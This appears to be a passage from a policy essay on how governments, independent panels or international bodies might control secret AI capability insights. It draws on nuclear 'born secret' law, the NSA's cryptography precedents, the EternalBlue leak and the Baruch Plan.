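The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, or using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the information. The definition does not depend on who worked the information out, so lawyers sometimes call such knowledge "born secret". It would presumably already cover an atomic weapon design that a researcher read from a model's activations. No equivalent law covers biology or AI training methods.

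Nobody knows how far US courts would let the government enforce such a rule. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the restriction was constitutional. The need for plutonium or highly enriched uranium also limits what a person can do with a bomb design, while a developer with a new training method may already have all the computers it needs.

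The third precedent is voluntary. In 1981, after the NSA had raised concerns about academic research, a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and the cryptographers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The arrangement let the agency see research early without a new law, much as its reported 2026 proposal would, though that proposal might also require clearances. But the 1981 arrangement depended on researchers wanting to publish, so it offers no way to learn about insights that a company intends to keep secret. The US government tried stricter controls on the use and export of encryption in the 1990s and ultimately failed.

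The main objection to government control is that a government can use the knowledge itself. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so if it learned of a weakness first, it could have time to exploit it before anyone else applied a fix. The agency similarly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company, until hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and released it in 2017. Criminals and foreign states then used the tool in attacks around the world, including the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals.

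Public oversight is difficult when the control is secret. VandeHei compares the NSA's involvement to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, though he considers its handling of the encryption findings smart. Heads of state and military officials are also on Forethought's list of people who might attempt an AI-enabled coup, so moving an insight from a company to a government could give it to someone who already commands an army.

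### Independent panels

A panel of outside experts can judge a finding without being able to make much use of it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed the lattice results in two weeks, explained its reasoning in public and gave practical advice. It also estimated the attack's cost itself instead of relying on Anthropic's estimate.

The group can assess only what companies show it. Its published assessment covers the lattice results, but the group cannot require companies to share the others. It urged AI companies to voluntarily share more, including which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. That would help because a failed attack by a leading model is some evidence that a system is safe.

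Independent reviewers may also be harder to find in AI than in cryptography. The group's members serve in a personal capacity, and most work at universities, though a few have ties to technology companies. In AI, many of the people best able to assess a new training method work for developers that would compete to use it. A reviewer could tell their employer the main idea without copying any documents.

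### International bodies

A body that several countries control could reassure governments that no single state was exploiting an insight. This matters because secrecy in one country alarms others and discoveries cross borders anyway. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the AI companies' cryptography work. A country that shared such findings through an international body would have less to lose from theft, and other countries might have less reason to race.

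Existing bodies mostly inspect physical things. The International Atomic Energy Agency can measure uranium and put seals on equipment, but an insight about training could fit in a short message. Inspectors could more easily check which large models a developer had trained, and perhaps who had examined them, than what those people had learned. Countries have often refused inspection even for physical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

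The leading country also has to agree to give something up. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Rivals would object just as strongly to an AI treaty that let the leader keep its insights during the negotiations, and the leader would be reluctant to give them up in return for only a promise.

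### Dividing the job

Several organisations could share control. A law could require developers to tell a small panel, within 30 days, about any insight that gave them a large advantage. In the five-rival example, rivals would probably take much longer than that to find it. The panel could judge the danger and decide who else needed the details. The government would enforce the deadline and learn that a report existed, but would receive the method only if the panel agreed.

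No country is known to have tried this for capability insights, and a developer could evade it by claiming an insight was unimportant. Auditors with access to internal research records could check some of those claims, and legal protection for employees who report violations would make evasion riskier. The panel would have to stay small because each extra member makes a leak more likely, as Conjecture calculated for its own staff. But a small panel is easier to bribe or pressure, so the law would need to limit members' terms and bar them from working for a developer soon afterwards.
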